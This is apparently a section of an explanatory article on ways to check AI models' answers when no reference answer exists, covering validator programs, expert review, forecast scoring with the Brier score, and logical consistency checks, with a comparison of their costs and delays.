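Some open problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a curve with a certain property. For these, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems includes a program that tests each proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that a solution counts towards a model's score only after a mathematician confirms it.

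Such programs can also fail. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. If the object a problem asks for does not exist, no answer can pass. The collection's developers estimate that this is true of 10–40% of its problems. A Lean test avoids this difficulty by accepting a disproof.

Expert review can be used on any written argument, but it takes a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, a test built from mathematicians' own research, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing submission. The contributors had already solved the problems but had never published their proofs, so the models had no reference, but the organisers knew that each problem had a solution. Other fields could do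 the same by testing models on recent findings before publishing them.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions have no answer today but will have one on a known date. A tester can record a model's forecast for an election or next year's inflation rate and score it once the result is known. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. This is the squared error that Jenane and colleagues used in training, so it also rewards an honest probability.

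A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, because events with a true probability of 70% don't happen 30% of the time. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 independent events, between 61 and 79 of them will usually happen. A hundred outcomes are therefore enough to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 50%, but not reliably from one of 65%. The events also need to be fairly independent, since a hundred forecasts about one election may all be wrong for the same reason.

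Asking about past events would avoid the wait for results, but those results may be in the model's training data or turn up in a web search. The safest approach is to store the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

Open conjectures have no fixed date for being settled, but forecasts about them can be scored once they are. Suppose a tester had asked a model in August 2026 how likely each of the 68 Erdős conjectures was to be true. The tester could now score the forecasts for those that people or models have since settled. Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture, so a model that gave it an 80% chance of being true would get a Brier score of 0.64 on it. The solved conjectures are probably easier than the rest, so a model that scores well on them might not do as well on the others.

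For many undocumented facts, waiting doesn't help. No future event will reveal where the poet Lena Corti was born unless someone finds a record of it.

### Contradictions between answers

A tester can detect some errors immediately by asking questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a certain party will win the next election and 0.5 that it will not. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Whatever the true probability of a win is, the two errors total at least 0.2, so at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more.

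A bettor could profit from this mistake without knowing anything about the election. At its own prices, the model would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if A happens and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if A doesn't happen. A bettor who sold it both tickets would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 in either case.

The Brier score shows the same loss. Subtracting 0.1 from each probability gives 0.6 and 0.4, which improves the combined score whatever happens:

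| Outcome | Score with 0.7 and 0.5 | Score with 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| A does not happen | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Other logical relations provide further checks:

| Relation | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two events | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | 0.5 for both, but 0.4 for A |
| A later deadline | P(by 2030) ≤ P(by 2035) | 0.6 by 2030, but 0.45 by 2035 |
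| One event given another | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.45 for both, but 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records getting worse over time, which is impossible. Chess engines play far better than people, so the first result shows that even a very strong system can give contradictory answers, and that a contradiction is not evidence that the system is poor overall.

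In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) proposed a general measure of a forecaster's inconsistency, based on the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency can therefore indicate early which forecaster is better, but the correlation does not show whether any particular forecast is accurate.

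These checks use different but related questions instead of repeating the same one, as repeated sampling does. If a model always gives a probability of 0.7 for one question and 0.5 for its opposite, its answers look stable under repetition, even though the two probabilities should add up to 1. These checks also work on facts with no reference. If a model's answer in one conversation is that Lena Corti was born in 1931, and its answer in another is that she turned 40 in 1960, at least one answer must be wrong.

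A set of answers must be consistent to be entirely correct, because true statements cannot contradict each other, but consistency is not sufficient because false statements can also agree. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 and "not A" a probability of 0.1 passes the check even if A turns out to be false. A model that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question also passes, although its answers are useless. A developer could guarantee a pass by having the program ask only about A and subtract the answer from 1 to get the probability of "not A", but this would not make the answer about A more accurate.

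A failed check also leaves some doubt about which answer is wrong. In the election example, 0.7 may be right and 0.5 wrong, or the reverse. Asking related questions can help locate the error, but several answers derived from the same false belief may agree with each other and make the correct answer look wrong.

### Comparing the four checks

| Check | If the answer passes | If it fails | Delay | Main cost |
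|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model validator | It is more likely to be right | It is less likely to be right, but validators reject many right answers | Minutes | Nine or more model verdicts, then an expert's time |
| Formal proof | The formal statement is proved | The attempt is incomplete or wrong, but the statement may be true | Hours to days | Computing, and a person who checks the formal statement |
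| Later resolution | The outcome agrees with the answer | The outcome contradicts the answer | Days to decades | Storing the answers and waiting |
| Logical consistency | Nobody has found a contradiction | At least one of the related answers is wrong | Minutes | A few extra questions |

The delay for a formal proof depends mostly on how long the proof takes to write. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each, including the search for the proof.

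Consistency checks take little effort, so evaluators can run them first on almost any answer. Validators can then help experts decide which of the remaining answers to examine. A formal proof can then settle a mathematical claim, provided the formal statement expresses the claim correctly. If the question is about a private or historical fact that nobody recorded, formal proof does not apply and no later event is expected to reveal the answer, so the available checks can expose some wrong answers but cannot confirm a right one.
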